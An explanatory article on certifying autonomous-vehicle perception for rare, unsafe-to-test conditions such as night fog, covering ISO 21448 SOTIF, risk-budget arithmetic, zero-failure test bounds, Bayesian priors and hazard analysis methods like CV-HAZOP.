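# Certifying machine perception for rare conditions that are unsafe to test

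## What it means to certify machine vision, and why ordinary testing is not enough

Machine perception is the part of an automated vehicle, drone or weapon that turns the output of cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings. Certifying it means showing, with evidence others can examine, that the whole system is acceptably safe despite perception errors in the conditions where people will use it. For most engineered products, much of that evidence comes from tests under the worst conditions the product is likely to meet. Machine perception is harder to test this way because some of the conditions in which it fails are rare, and a realistic test in them would endanger people.

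A driverless taxi whose detector relies mainly on cameras may serve a city where dense fog at night is unusual but does happen. On such a night, it must still detect a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. Fog droplets scatter light from the pedestrian and send part of the headlight beam back into the lens, so the image loses contrast. No one can ethically ask a person to walk in front of the taxi to test whether it stops. The company could wait to test the taxi in real fog, but foggy nights are rare, pedestrians crossing its path on those nights are rarer still, and a failure would be the accident the company wants to prevent.

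### From sensor data to objects

A camera records light as a grid of pixels. A lidar (light detection and ranging) sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A radar does much the same with radio waves and also measures how fast a reflecting object is approaching. These recordings contain no labels for objects such as pedestrians, so a detector, today usually a trained neural network, has to turn the pixels or points into a list of objects. The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, works from that list. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) studies a common kind of lidar detector. For each frame, meaning one point cloud, the detector outputs a three-dimensional box around every object it recognises, with a confidence for each box.

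*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensing yields raw properties, and understanding derives more abstract ones from them. For example, an aircraft derives its altitude from air pressure after correcting for temperature and weather. Together, these properties make up a world model. Every decision depends on that model, so even a flawless planner can still drive into a pedestrian who is missing from it.

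A detector can make two basic errors. It can miss an object or report one that doesn't exist. If the taxi's detector misses a pedestrian, the taxi drives on. If it reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the taxi may brake hard in moving traffic, and the car behind may hit it. A badly placed box is an intermediate case. Patel and Jung, who worked on detecting cars, count a detection as correct only if its box and the true box overlap in at least half of the total volume the two boxes cover, so a box around a real car can still count as wrong.

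Engineers can remove some false detections by discarding every detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, but this also removes some correct ones. Patel and Jung point out that each correct detection lost this way is a car that the planner never receives. A detector that reports nothing makes no false detections, so Patel and Jung give both the share of false detections among those accepted and the share of correct detections that survive the threshold. Neither figure counts a car for which the detector produced no box. This omission is serious in fog, where the most likely failure is a pedestrian who leaves no usable trace in the image.

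### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Safety engineering for cars developed around failures. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for functional safety, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip or a software bug. It rests on the assumption that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended. That assumption does not hold for the taxi in fog, whose camera and software can both meet their specifications and still fail to detect the pedestrian.

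The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers this kind of danger in a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, such as when it omits the visibility at which the taxi must still detect a person in dark clothes, or in performance, such as when the camera cannot meet a specified requirement. ISO (2022) acknowledges that such insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies. For example, replacing a broken camera with another of the same model fixes the fault but does not improve detection in fog.

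The standard defines a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings, and a scenario as a sequence of scenes with the actions and events that connect them. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that makes the system react in a way that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the limited accuracy of the perception.

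A causal chain leads from there to the harm. In the taxi, fog activates a weakness of the camera detector, which then outputs no box. If the taxi also has a lidar that supplies the missing box, the failure may have no further effect. If the lidar fails in the same fog, the taxi keeps its speed, which is hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. Harm follows if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time. A driver might regain control in a car with level 2 automation, where a human has to watch the road, but a driverless taxi is a level 4 system and must handle its own emergencies.

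*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a case study of a pedestrian about to step out from between parked cars, treats the scenario as hazardous in the SOTIF sense only if the vehicle behaves hazardously in it. By the same reasoning, fog alone does not make a scenario hazardous. A foggy street at night may be a harmless scenario if the taxi slows to walking pace.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, including roads, weather and speeds, in which a driving automation system is designed to operate. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified", so the ODD is a statement of intent. The detector may still fail in dense fog even if the ODD includes it, and excluding fog protects pedestrians only if the taxi can detect the fog.

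### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts all scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the resulting four areas, which look like this for the taxi:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian on a crossing in clear daylight, for whom the taxi reliably stops | Area 2: dense fog at night, in which engineers know that the detector loses pedestrians |
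| Unknown | Area 4: a situation nobody has listed, which the taxi handles safely | Area 3: a situation nobody has listed, in which the detector fails |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. Finding a dangerous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2. Fixing the system, or keeping it out of that scenario, moves the scenario to area 1. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), verification, which checks a system against its requirements, concentrates on area 2, while validation, which assesses whether the system is safe enough in real use, concentrates on area 3. *PCICF* (2025) retells the standard's example of area 3, in which a detector ignores a person on a skateboard because skateboards move faster than the pedestrians in its training data.

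The scheme sorts scenarios without weighing them by exposure, the share of operating time that a vehicle spends in a given condition. This limits its usefulness for fog. Dense fog at night belongs in area 2 once someone has identified it, even though the developers may have no idea how often the detector fails there. The boundary between areas 2 and 3 is also unclear, since fog combined with an oncoming headlight and a person pushing a pram may affect the detector quite differently from fog alone.

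The activities follow the order of the standard's clauses, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises. Developers first specify and design the function (Clause 5). They then identify the hazards and set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk at which the vehicle counts as safe enough (Clause 6). They exclude a hazard if people can generally control it or if it injures no one. Neither exclusion applies to a taxi driving towards a pedestrian it has not detected. The developers then search for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them (Clause 7). If the search shows that the function is not safe enough as designed, they improve or restrict it (Clause 8) and return to the specification.

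Otherwise, developers choose a strategy for verification and validation (Clause 9). It includes validation targets, which are measurable values, such as a stated number of hours without hazardous behaviour, used to support the claim that the vehicle meets the acceptance criterion. Developers can also use this criterion to set performance targets for single elements, such as a limit on the detector's rate of missed pedestrians. They then evaluate the known scenarios (Clause 10) and the unknown ones (Clause 11). For unknown scenarios, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and running fleets for long periods. Developers then review the whole argument and make a recommendation on release (Clause 12). Some risk always remains, and monitoring in the field (Clause 13) is used, among other purposes, to check whether they estimated it correctly. ISO added Clause 13 in 2022; it was not in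 the standard's 2019 forerunner.

### Why testing falls short

The traditional way to validate driver assistance is to drive test vehicles on public roads and count what goes wrong. Betschinske and colleagues report that this has worked up to level 2, but that validating higher levels of automation this way would require more driving than anyone can carry out. They examined the published proposals for reducing the effort, using emergency braking as their test case. They found that every proposal had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

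ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a commentary by an industry body for testing standards, written before the standard's 2022 edition, puts far more trust in simulation. It argues that engineers can test a steering rod physically, but that sensors and software interact in too many situations, few of which anyone can reproduce on demand. Both positions are partly right. Simulation can supply any number of foggy nights, but only measurements in real fog can show that the simulated fog affects a camera as real fog does.

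This would matter less if engineers could reason from the tests they can run to the ones they cannot. They can do this for the steering rod, because if it holds under a small load and a large one, the mechanics of steel imply that it will hold under the loads in between. Machine learning removes much of the basis for this reasoning. As McDermid and colleagues explain, a machine learning system acquires its task from data that represent experience of it, so its developers never define the objectives directly.

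The requirement "detect pedestrians" does not specify whether a system must detect a person on a skateboard, a child half hidden by a van or a man lying in the road, or at what distance and in how much fog. Somebody has to decide each of these cases, and the list is never complete. In practice, the training images serve as the definition, so any case missing from them is also missing from the requirement, often without anyone noticing.

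The trained network may also behave erratically in conditions between those engineers have tested. Patel and colleagues name two weaknesses, unpredictable reactions to new events and inconsistent reactions to similar inputs. Suppose the taxi detects a test figure when visibility is 80 metres and again when it is 40. Performance often changes smoothly, so the taxi may well detect the figure at 60 metres too, but its training does not guarantee this.

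Averages across conditions can also be misleading. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of driving models under artificial sensor noise, found that a single noise limit for all situations was far too strict in four of six scenarios. It also found that two disturbances could cause the same average error in the planned path but differ in how severe their worst failures were. Patel and Jung found some detector thresholds that kept false detections within a limit in clear weather but not in rain. However, this result relies on counting single frames, which are not independent of one another. When they counted whole recordings instead, neither of their two datasets was large enough to be conclusive.

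### The standards, and what "certify" can mean

Four other documents fill in around ISO 26262 and ISO 21448:

- ISO/PAS 8800, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses risk from the errors of AI components in road vehicles, chiefly those built with machine learning.
- ISO/TS 5083, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of whole driving systems at levels 3 and 4.
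- UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision; it centres on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a stated use, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition.
- AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides developers in building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component.

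Opinions differ on how much ISO 21448 covers by itself. The 2022 edition extended its scope to every level of driving automation, but *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for levels 3 to 5 and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

That first edition, from June 2022, is still current, though ISO lists it as due for revision. Work on a replacement began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, the project entry from DIN, the German standards body. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, so its wording may still change a good deal.

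"Certify" can mean that an assessor confirms a product conforms to a standard, that a regulator approves a vehicle for the road, or that a maker declares its own product compliant. The boundaries between these meanings are loose. UL Standards & Engagement accepts both self-assessment and independent assessment for UL 4600, and ASAM expected ISO 21448 to become one pillar of official vehicle approval.

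The ISO 21448 process ends in a recommendation for release, and developers can choose among several ways of setting the acceptance criterion. McDermid and colleagues describe standards of this type as setting goals and giving assessment methods only in broad terms. Two taxi companies could therefore conform to the standard but run different risks in fog, depending on the criterion each chose and how good its evidence is about encounters with pedestrians that it could never test.

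## Setting the risk target and working out how much testing it would take

The acceptance criterion a company chooses is a limit on the harm the whole vehicle may cause, and it largely determines how much evidence the company has to collect. The company uses this limit to derive its validation targets and any performance targets for single elements such as the detector.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard permits purely qualitative criteria, even though its examples are quantitative. Without a numerical target, though, nobody can say how much testing is enough.

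### Choosing the acceptance criterion

The most familiar benchmark is the human driver. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, put the average driver in Germany at about 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, or one in 100,000 hours. They treat this as a minimum because they expect the real target to be better than good drivers achieve. Deaths are much rarer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at a city speed of 25 miles per hour. A target of "as safe as a human driver" therefore has to specify which harm and which drivers. Both figures also average over all weather. A comparison in fog would need the human accident rate per hour of driving in fog, which requires an estimate of how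 many hours people drive in it.

A second approach, positive risk balance, lets the system introduce new risks if it removes more risk than it adds. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) combines it with the human benchmark, so that the remaining risk should be no greater than that of a competent human driver and the net safety benefit should outweigh any new risks. However, the people who benefit may not be the people who bear the new risk. A taxi that prevents ten deaths in clear weather and causes one extra death in fog has a positive balance, even though it puts people who walk in fog at greater risk. ISO 21448 restricts this trade. As Putze and colleagues quote it, developers must also show that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users.

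Developers can also adopt a fixed rate. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) aims for 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour from sensing mistakes, which is also civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, according to Putze and colleagues. A fixed rate avoids the dispute over which drivers to compare with, but somebody still has to justify the number, and this one is ten thousand times lower than the German accident rate.

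The standard's other rationales include requiring a new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces (GAMAB, a French abbreviation) and tying the added risk to the lowest natural death rate of any age group (minimal endogenous mortality). Another, ALARP, requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which can demand more than a numerical limit does. For example, a company that already meets the limit would still have to fit a thermal camera if it would halve missed detections in fog at modest cost.

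### The false-braking example

An annex of ISO/PAS 21448:2019, the standard's forerunner, is a worked example of how to define and validate an acceptable false alarm rate for automatic emergency braking. The hazard is a rear-end collision after a false detection. Annex C of the 2022 edition also works through false braking, and Betschinske and colleagues set out the steps.

In that example, false braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The average distance between such collisions can be estimated from traffic statistics by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With made-up figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, this gives one collision per 2 million kilometres. A safety factor can make the limit stricter. The validation target is then a distance the car must drive without a single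 false braking. It equals −ln(d) divided by the allowed rate, where d is the developer's accepted chance of passing a car that is only just unacceptable. For d = 5%, the distance is about 6 million kilometres.

Betschinske and colleagues note that this benchmark is too strict because most false braking injures nobody, but also too lenient because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision that the statistics count. The annex's correction for the first problem divides the allowed rate of harm by the combined probability that false braking happens where it can do harm, that nobody then averts the collision, and that the result is severe enough to count. If that probability is 1 in 100, false braking may be 100 times as frequent and the test distance falls to 60,000 kilometres.

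Putze and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the hundredfold saving. The formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, but several may lead to the same injury and have to share the limit. It also treats probabilities from field data as the same for every vehicle, although an automated vehicle's route planning changes its exposure. For example, one that favours motorways will be behind trucks more often than one that avoids them.

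Confidence matters as well. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard sets no minimum and uses 67% in its example, at which a car exactly at the limit would pass one time in three. By the formula above, moving to 99% multiplies the distance by about 4.2. (They give 4.6, which is the increase from 63%.)

### The zero-failure bound

The formula for the test distance is one version of a general result. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a system this bad to pass with a probability of at most d:

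(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ d

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(d). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so 95% confidence takes about 3/p trials without a failure. The exact figure is 299 trials for a limit of 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. Continuous driving is measured in hours instead of trials. At a constant failure rate r, the chance of t hours without failure is e^(−rt), so 95% confidence takes about 3/r hours without a failure.

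The 95% confidence level means that a system at or beyond the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on which systems are submitted. For example, if a company submitted only bad systems, every one that passed would be bad.

The bound is also the minimum, because it assumes no failures. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7/p trials, and one that allows two needs 6.3/p. The tester has to fix the number of allowed failures beforehand because, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, extending a test after a failure gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. Even a system with a tenth of the permitted failure rate has a 26% chance of failing the zero-failure test. A system needs a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit to pass 95% of the time.

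### Dividing the risk between fog and everything else

A vehicle's overall failure rate is a weighted sum. For each condition, multiply the exposure w (the share of operating time) by the failure rate r in that condition, and add the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

The exposures add up to one, provided every hour belongs to exactly one condition. Replacing every rate with the largest cannot lower the sum, and the result equals that largest rate, so R cannot exceed the rate in the worst condition. Patel and Jung use the same inequality for detector errors. If a system meets a limit in every condition, it meets it under any mix of weather, as long as its behaviour within each condition stays the same. But a system can meet the limit on average and still have a very high rate in a rare condition.

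Putze and colleagues propose a longer version that follows the causal chain. For each triggering condition, they multiply its probability by the probabilities of hazardous behaviour, a hazardous event and harm, each conditional on everything before it. The sum of these products is an upper limit on the probability of harm, but only if developers have identified every chain that can cause it.

The table applies the simple version to the taxi, and all its figures are illustrative. A "hazardous miss" means the taxi fails to detect a pedestrian in its path in time to stop.

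| Quantity | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| Total budget | 10⁻⁷ hazardous misses per hour of operation |
| Exposure to fog | 0.1% of hours |
| Part of the budget given to fog | 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation |
| Rate allowed in fog | 10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per fog hour |
| Failure-free fog hours needed at 95% | 3 ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 300,000 |
| Ordinary driving that contains them | 300,000 ÷ 0.001 = 300 million hours |
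| Pedestrian encounters | one per 100 fog hours |
| Miss probability allowed per encounter | 10⁻⁵ × 100 = 10⁻³ |
| Independent encounters needed, none missed | about 3,000 |

A thousand taxis driving day and night would take 34 years to cover 300 million hours. The rarity of fog does not affect this figure, because if fog were ten times rarer, the allowed rate per fog hour would be ten times higher and the two changes would cancel out. The amount of ordinary driving depends only on fog's part of the budget, which is 10⁻⁸ per hour, and 3 ÷ 10⁻⁸ gives 300 million hours.

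How much of the risk budget to give fog is not a purely technical choice. Fog here gets a tenth of the budget for a thousandth of the hours, so the taxi may miss pedestrians about 110 times as often per hour in fog as in other conditions. If fog got only a thousandth of the budget, the taxi would have to be equally safe per hour in all weather, but the test would grow to 30 billion hours of ordinary driving, or 300,000 encounters. The company also needs to track how often its taxis drive in fog. If it expands to a city with fog in 1% of hours, the same detector, at 10⁻⁵ misses per fog hour, would use up the entire budget.

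The step from hours to encounters comes from *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020), and the 2022 standard adopted its method in an annex. In the paper's example, a vehicle is allowed at most one collision per 100,000 kilometres. It stays within that limit if it encounters fewer than one obstacle per 100 kilometres and fails to brake in time for fewer than one in 1,000 of them. One study can then measure how often obstacles appear on the road, and another can test the detector.

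The step reduces driving only when engineers can supply encounters in some other way, such as simulation. At one encounter per 100 fog hours, 3,000 encounters still take 300,000 fog hours to occur naturally. The step also lowers confidence slightly, because the chances of error in the two studies add up. If the company establishes both the encounter rate and the miss probability at 95% confidence, it can claim only 90% for the two multiplied together. To keep 95% overall, it could establish each at 97.5%, which raises the number of encounters to about 3,700.

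### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

Software engineers faced this problem long before automated taxis. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could feasibly quantify the reliability of life-critical software at the failure rates aviation demands. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the zero-failure bound requires 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 340,000 years of running one copy. They argued that redundancy does not solve the problem, because showing that separately written programs fail independently would take a similarly infeasible amount of testing.

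Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. For an assessor who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. This probability is one half when s equals t, so a system that has run for 10,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 10,000. Its record is almost no evidence that it would run for a billion.

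*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the argument to road vehicles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars kill no more often than human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is again the zero-failure bound, 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a fleet of 100 cars driving without pause would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

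A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the same distance in about six weeks, so mileage alone is less of an obstacle than it was when the largest fleets had fewer than 100 cars. But those cars would already be on public roads, exposing people to the risk the test is meant to measure. And 275 million miles of typical driving might include only 275,000 miles in fog.

One proposed shortcut is to test separate sensing systems one at a time. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* calculates that this reduces the examples needed from around 10⁹ to around 10⁵. In the fog example, a camera and a lidar that each miss one pedestrian in 32 would together miss around one in 1,000, and engineers could check each sensor with about 95 encounters. This works only if the two fail independently. Fog can weaken both at once, so the shortcut is least reliable in the kind of condition where reducing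 testing would help most. If both sensors always missed the same pedestrians, the pair would still miss one in 32, which is 32 times the permitted rate.

### What prior evidence can buy

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no evidence about a car except its mileage. No company would put a vehicle on the road without other grounds for thinking it safe, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues ask how much those grounds should count. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, addresses a problem with ordinary Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor describes prior beliefs as a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates. When a test produces few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which hardly anyone can justify.

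The conservative method asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, plus a floor below which no vehicle could go. Many distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a test without failures, that distribution has two points: probability θ that the rate is exactly ε, and probability 1 − θ that it lies just above the claimed limit p, where an unsafe vehicle has the best chance of passing unnoticed. After n failure-free miles, the odds that the vehicle meets the limit are approximately

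θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. When θ is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and only have to double, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. When θ is 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the requirement rises to 476 million miles. In the fog example, with a goal of one miss in 100,000 encounters, the same formula gives about 750 encounters when θ is 90% and about 5,200 when it is 10%, compared with 3,000 from the zero-failure bound. The two methods require the same amount of testing when θ is just under 50%.

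The conservative method does reduce the testing required, but the company must first justify 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than the claim it wants to prove. No amount of failure-free driving can then support a claim stricter than the goal, and failures increase the required mileage more than under other methods. With one death and a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles even at 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian calculation that starts from a uniform distribution.

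Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from safety subsystems that use no machine learning, such as a simple channel that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by established methods. This is plausible for many hazards but much less so in fog, since the channel must detect pedestrians before it can stop for them, and proving its logic correct does not show that its sensors work in fog. One of these researchers later wrote in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

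### How a target goes wrong

A company can do all this arithmetic correctly and still get a false result, most easily by pooling data from different driving conditions. Suppose it collects 3,000 pedestrian encounters in ordinary driving and the detector misses none. If encounters are spread evenly over operating hours, about three of them took place in fog. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten in fog, a hundred times the permitted share, would have a 73% chance of detecting all three.

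Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate a separate failure rate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and record the uncertainty of each estimate. They then weight the estimates by how often each combination occurs. On a camera detector trained on road images, this exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had not shown. However, each combination needs its own data, and the number of combinations grows quickly, from eight with three yes-or-no conditions to 1,024 with ten.

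Dependence between trials can inflate the number of trials counted as evidence. A camera records many frames of the same pedestrian in the same fog, and if the detector misses the pedestrian in the first frame, it will probably miss them in the next. If a detector misses the pedestrian in half of all frames and has 20 frames in which to react, it would miss the pedestrian in all 20 about once in a million encounters if the frames were independent, but in half of all encounters if they were completely dependent. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case and take no credit for repeated frames. Patel and Jung counted whole recordings because of dependence, which left them with too little data. The larger of their two datasets has 150 recordings, and a limit of 1 in 100 requires at least 299. Even separate encounters may not be independent if they all come from one foggy night on one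 street.

The records may lack the necessary detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log shows only four failures, the assessor has to guess how many were of the dangerous kind. They found that even assessors who try to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

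Finally, the zero-failure bound assumes a constant failure rate, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists software updates among the reasons this may not hold. For example, retraining a detector to recognise people on skateboards may alter how it handles pedestrians in fog. Strictly, every new version sets the count back to zero, unless the company can argue that the new version is no worse than the old.

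The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues calculates how much more driving is needed when there is doubt about that argument. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles that its strong prior required. If the company is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further driving. At 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs 170 million, well over twice what the original version needed, because the strong prior belief was about the old software and applies to the new version only through the claim that it is no worse.

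## Finding the conditions that make a vision system fail

The taxi company could give fog a share of its risk budget only because somebody had thought of it. A condition that nobody has listed gets no limit and no test. Developers draw up the list under Clause 7 of ISO 21448, then evaluate how the system responds to each condition and whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

Developers can largely choose their own method, because ISO put its guidance on scenario and system analyses in a non-binding, informative annex. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2021), published a year before the 2022 edition, Adee, Gansch and colleagues objected that the standard listed factors to consider but gave no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions.

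Developers can start from a known limit of a component, such as a camera's need for contrast, and ask which scenes would exceed it. They can also start from a condition, such as fog, and ask which components it would disturb. Either way, they need to trace the causal chain from the condition to the manoeuvre.

### Two causal chains

Suppose the taxi drives at 50 km/h on a foggy night when visibility is 50 metres. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which a dark object keeps only 5% of its contrast, and direct light fades at the same exponential rate. About 17% of the light remains after 30 metres and 41% after 15 metres. Light from the headlights has to travel to the pedestrian and back, so only about 3% remains on its return from a pedestrian 30 metres away and 17% from one 15 metres away. The fog droplets also create glare, so a pedestrian at 30 metres may differ from the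 background by less than the sensor's noise.

Suppose an automated taxi is travelling at about 50 km/h and its detector first registers a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. The planner had no reason to slow down earlier. If the taxi takes half a second to react, it travels 7 metres, leaving 8 metres to brake. Stopping at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres, so the taxi hits the pedestrian at roughly 32 km/h. At an initial speed of 40 km/h, it would have stopped in time. These figures are illustrative, but engineers can check each step in such a sequence, including the distance at which the detector must register the pedestrian, which is 21 metres at 50 km/h.

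When the sun is low ahead of the car and the road is wet, the surface reflects the sun like a mirror. The camera then has to record this glare and a pedestrian in shadow in the same image. A shorter exposure makes the pedestrian appear black, but without it the glare spreads over the pixels around the pedestrian. The detector may then miss the pedestrian, or it may mistake a bright streak on the asphalt for a lane marking, causing the car to steer out of its lane.

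Apart from its effect on the camera, the water also lengthens the braking distance. A wet road is therefore both a cause of the error and a reason the error hurts somebody. An analyst who considers only how weather affects sensors will underestimate the danger.

Different weather conditions can cause opposite errors in the same type of sensor. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) analysed the emergency brake of a robot vehicle with four lidars. They expected heavy fog, with visibility below 200 metres, to make the lidars report droplets as objects, so that the robot brakes unnecessarily. They expected heavy snow to shorten the lidars' range until the robot detects an obstacle too late.

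In their analysis, heavy rain affects braking. The robot's safe-distance formula assumes braking at 5 m/s² and gives about 40 metres at 50 km/h. If wet asphalt halved the braking, the robot would need about 52 metres, so it would hit an obstacle even if it had detected it perfectly.

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues added one condition at a time to keep the cause of each hazard clear. That is a sensible way to start, but low sun and a wet road would appear in separate rows, and neither row would include the sun's reflection off the wet road.

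### Guide words and the errors they find

Chemical engineers developed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) for pipework. They apply a fixed set of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to each flow in a plant and ask what would happen. CV-HAZOP applies this method to computer vision, covering the whole chain from light source and air to lens, sensor electronics and algorithm. For example, "more" particles in the air suggests fog, and a light source in the wrong position suggests low sun.

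*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) applies the guide words at a later point, where the perception system passes its model of the world to the planner. It drops "before" and "after" from the eleven classical guide words, reinterprets the rest and adds "intermittent". "No" means that the system missed an object, "as well as" means that it reported an object that does not exist, and "other than" means that it classified an object wrongly, as when a Tesla classified the moon as an amber traffic light. For each deviation, the analyst records the hazard, the driving situation, the consequences, the credible causes and any resulting safety requirement.

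Their example of "intermittent" is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg. The software reclassified her repeatedly in the last seconds and identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. Each time it changed her class, it discarded the record of her movement, so at one point it predicted that she would continue along the turn lanes instead of crossing the road. A table with one row for "missed" and one for "misclassified" could easily have omitted this failure, because the danger came from the repeated changes of class.

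Guide words applied at this point are good for identifying errors but not the conditions that cause them. "Late detection of a pedestrian" follows mechanically from the table, but the analyst has to fill in the causes from memory, and will include fog only if someone on the team knows about it. CV-HAZOP is better at identifying conditions because its guide words also apply to the light and the air. But it produces a very long list, and many of the entries will be harmless for any particular vehicle. Molloy and McDermid warn of a combinatorial explosion even in their smaller version, and advise analysts to pick a suitable level of detail and skip guide words that repeat earlier results.

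### How long an error has to last

Analysts can calculate when intermittent errors become dangerous by using an error-pattern model such as STEAM and its companion method, MoSAFE. They first establish how much wrong braking leads to a collision, then work backwards to find which sequences of detector errors would cause that much wrong braking.

In this example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It starts braking gently, at 1 m/s², from 117.5 metres away, which would stop it 5 metres short after 15 seconds. Whenever the detector loses the vehicle, the car stops braking and speeds up again at 1 m/s², up to a maximum of 15 m/s. Once the detector recovers, the car can brake at up to 8 m/s².

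The car does not collide if the interruptions total less than 1.97 seconds, however they are distributed. An interruption of that length is just enough to cause contact if it comes at the worst moment, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is 8 metres from the vehicle. About 0.8 seconds more interruption can raise the impact speed to 28 km/h. At the start of the approach, though, the car could lose the vehicle for 6.9 seconds and still stop in time.

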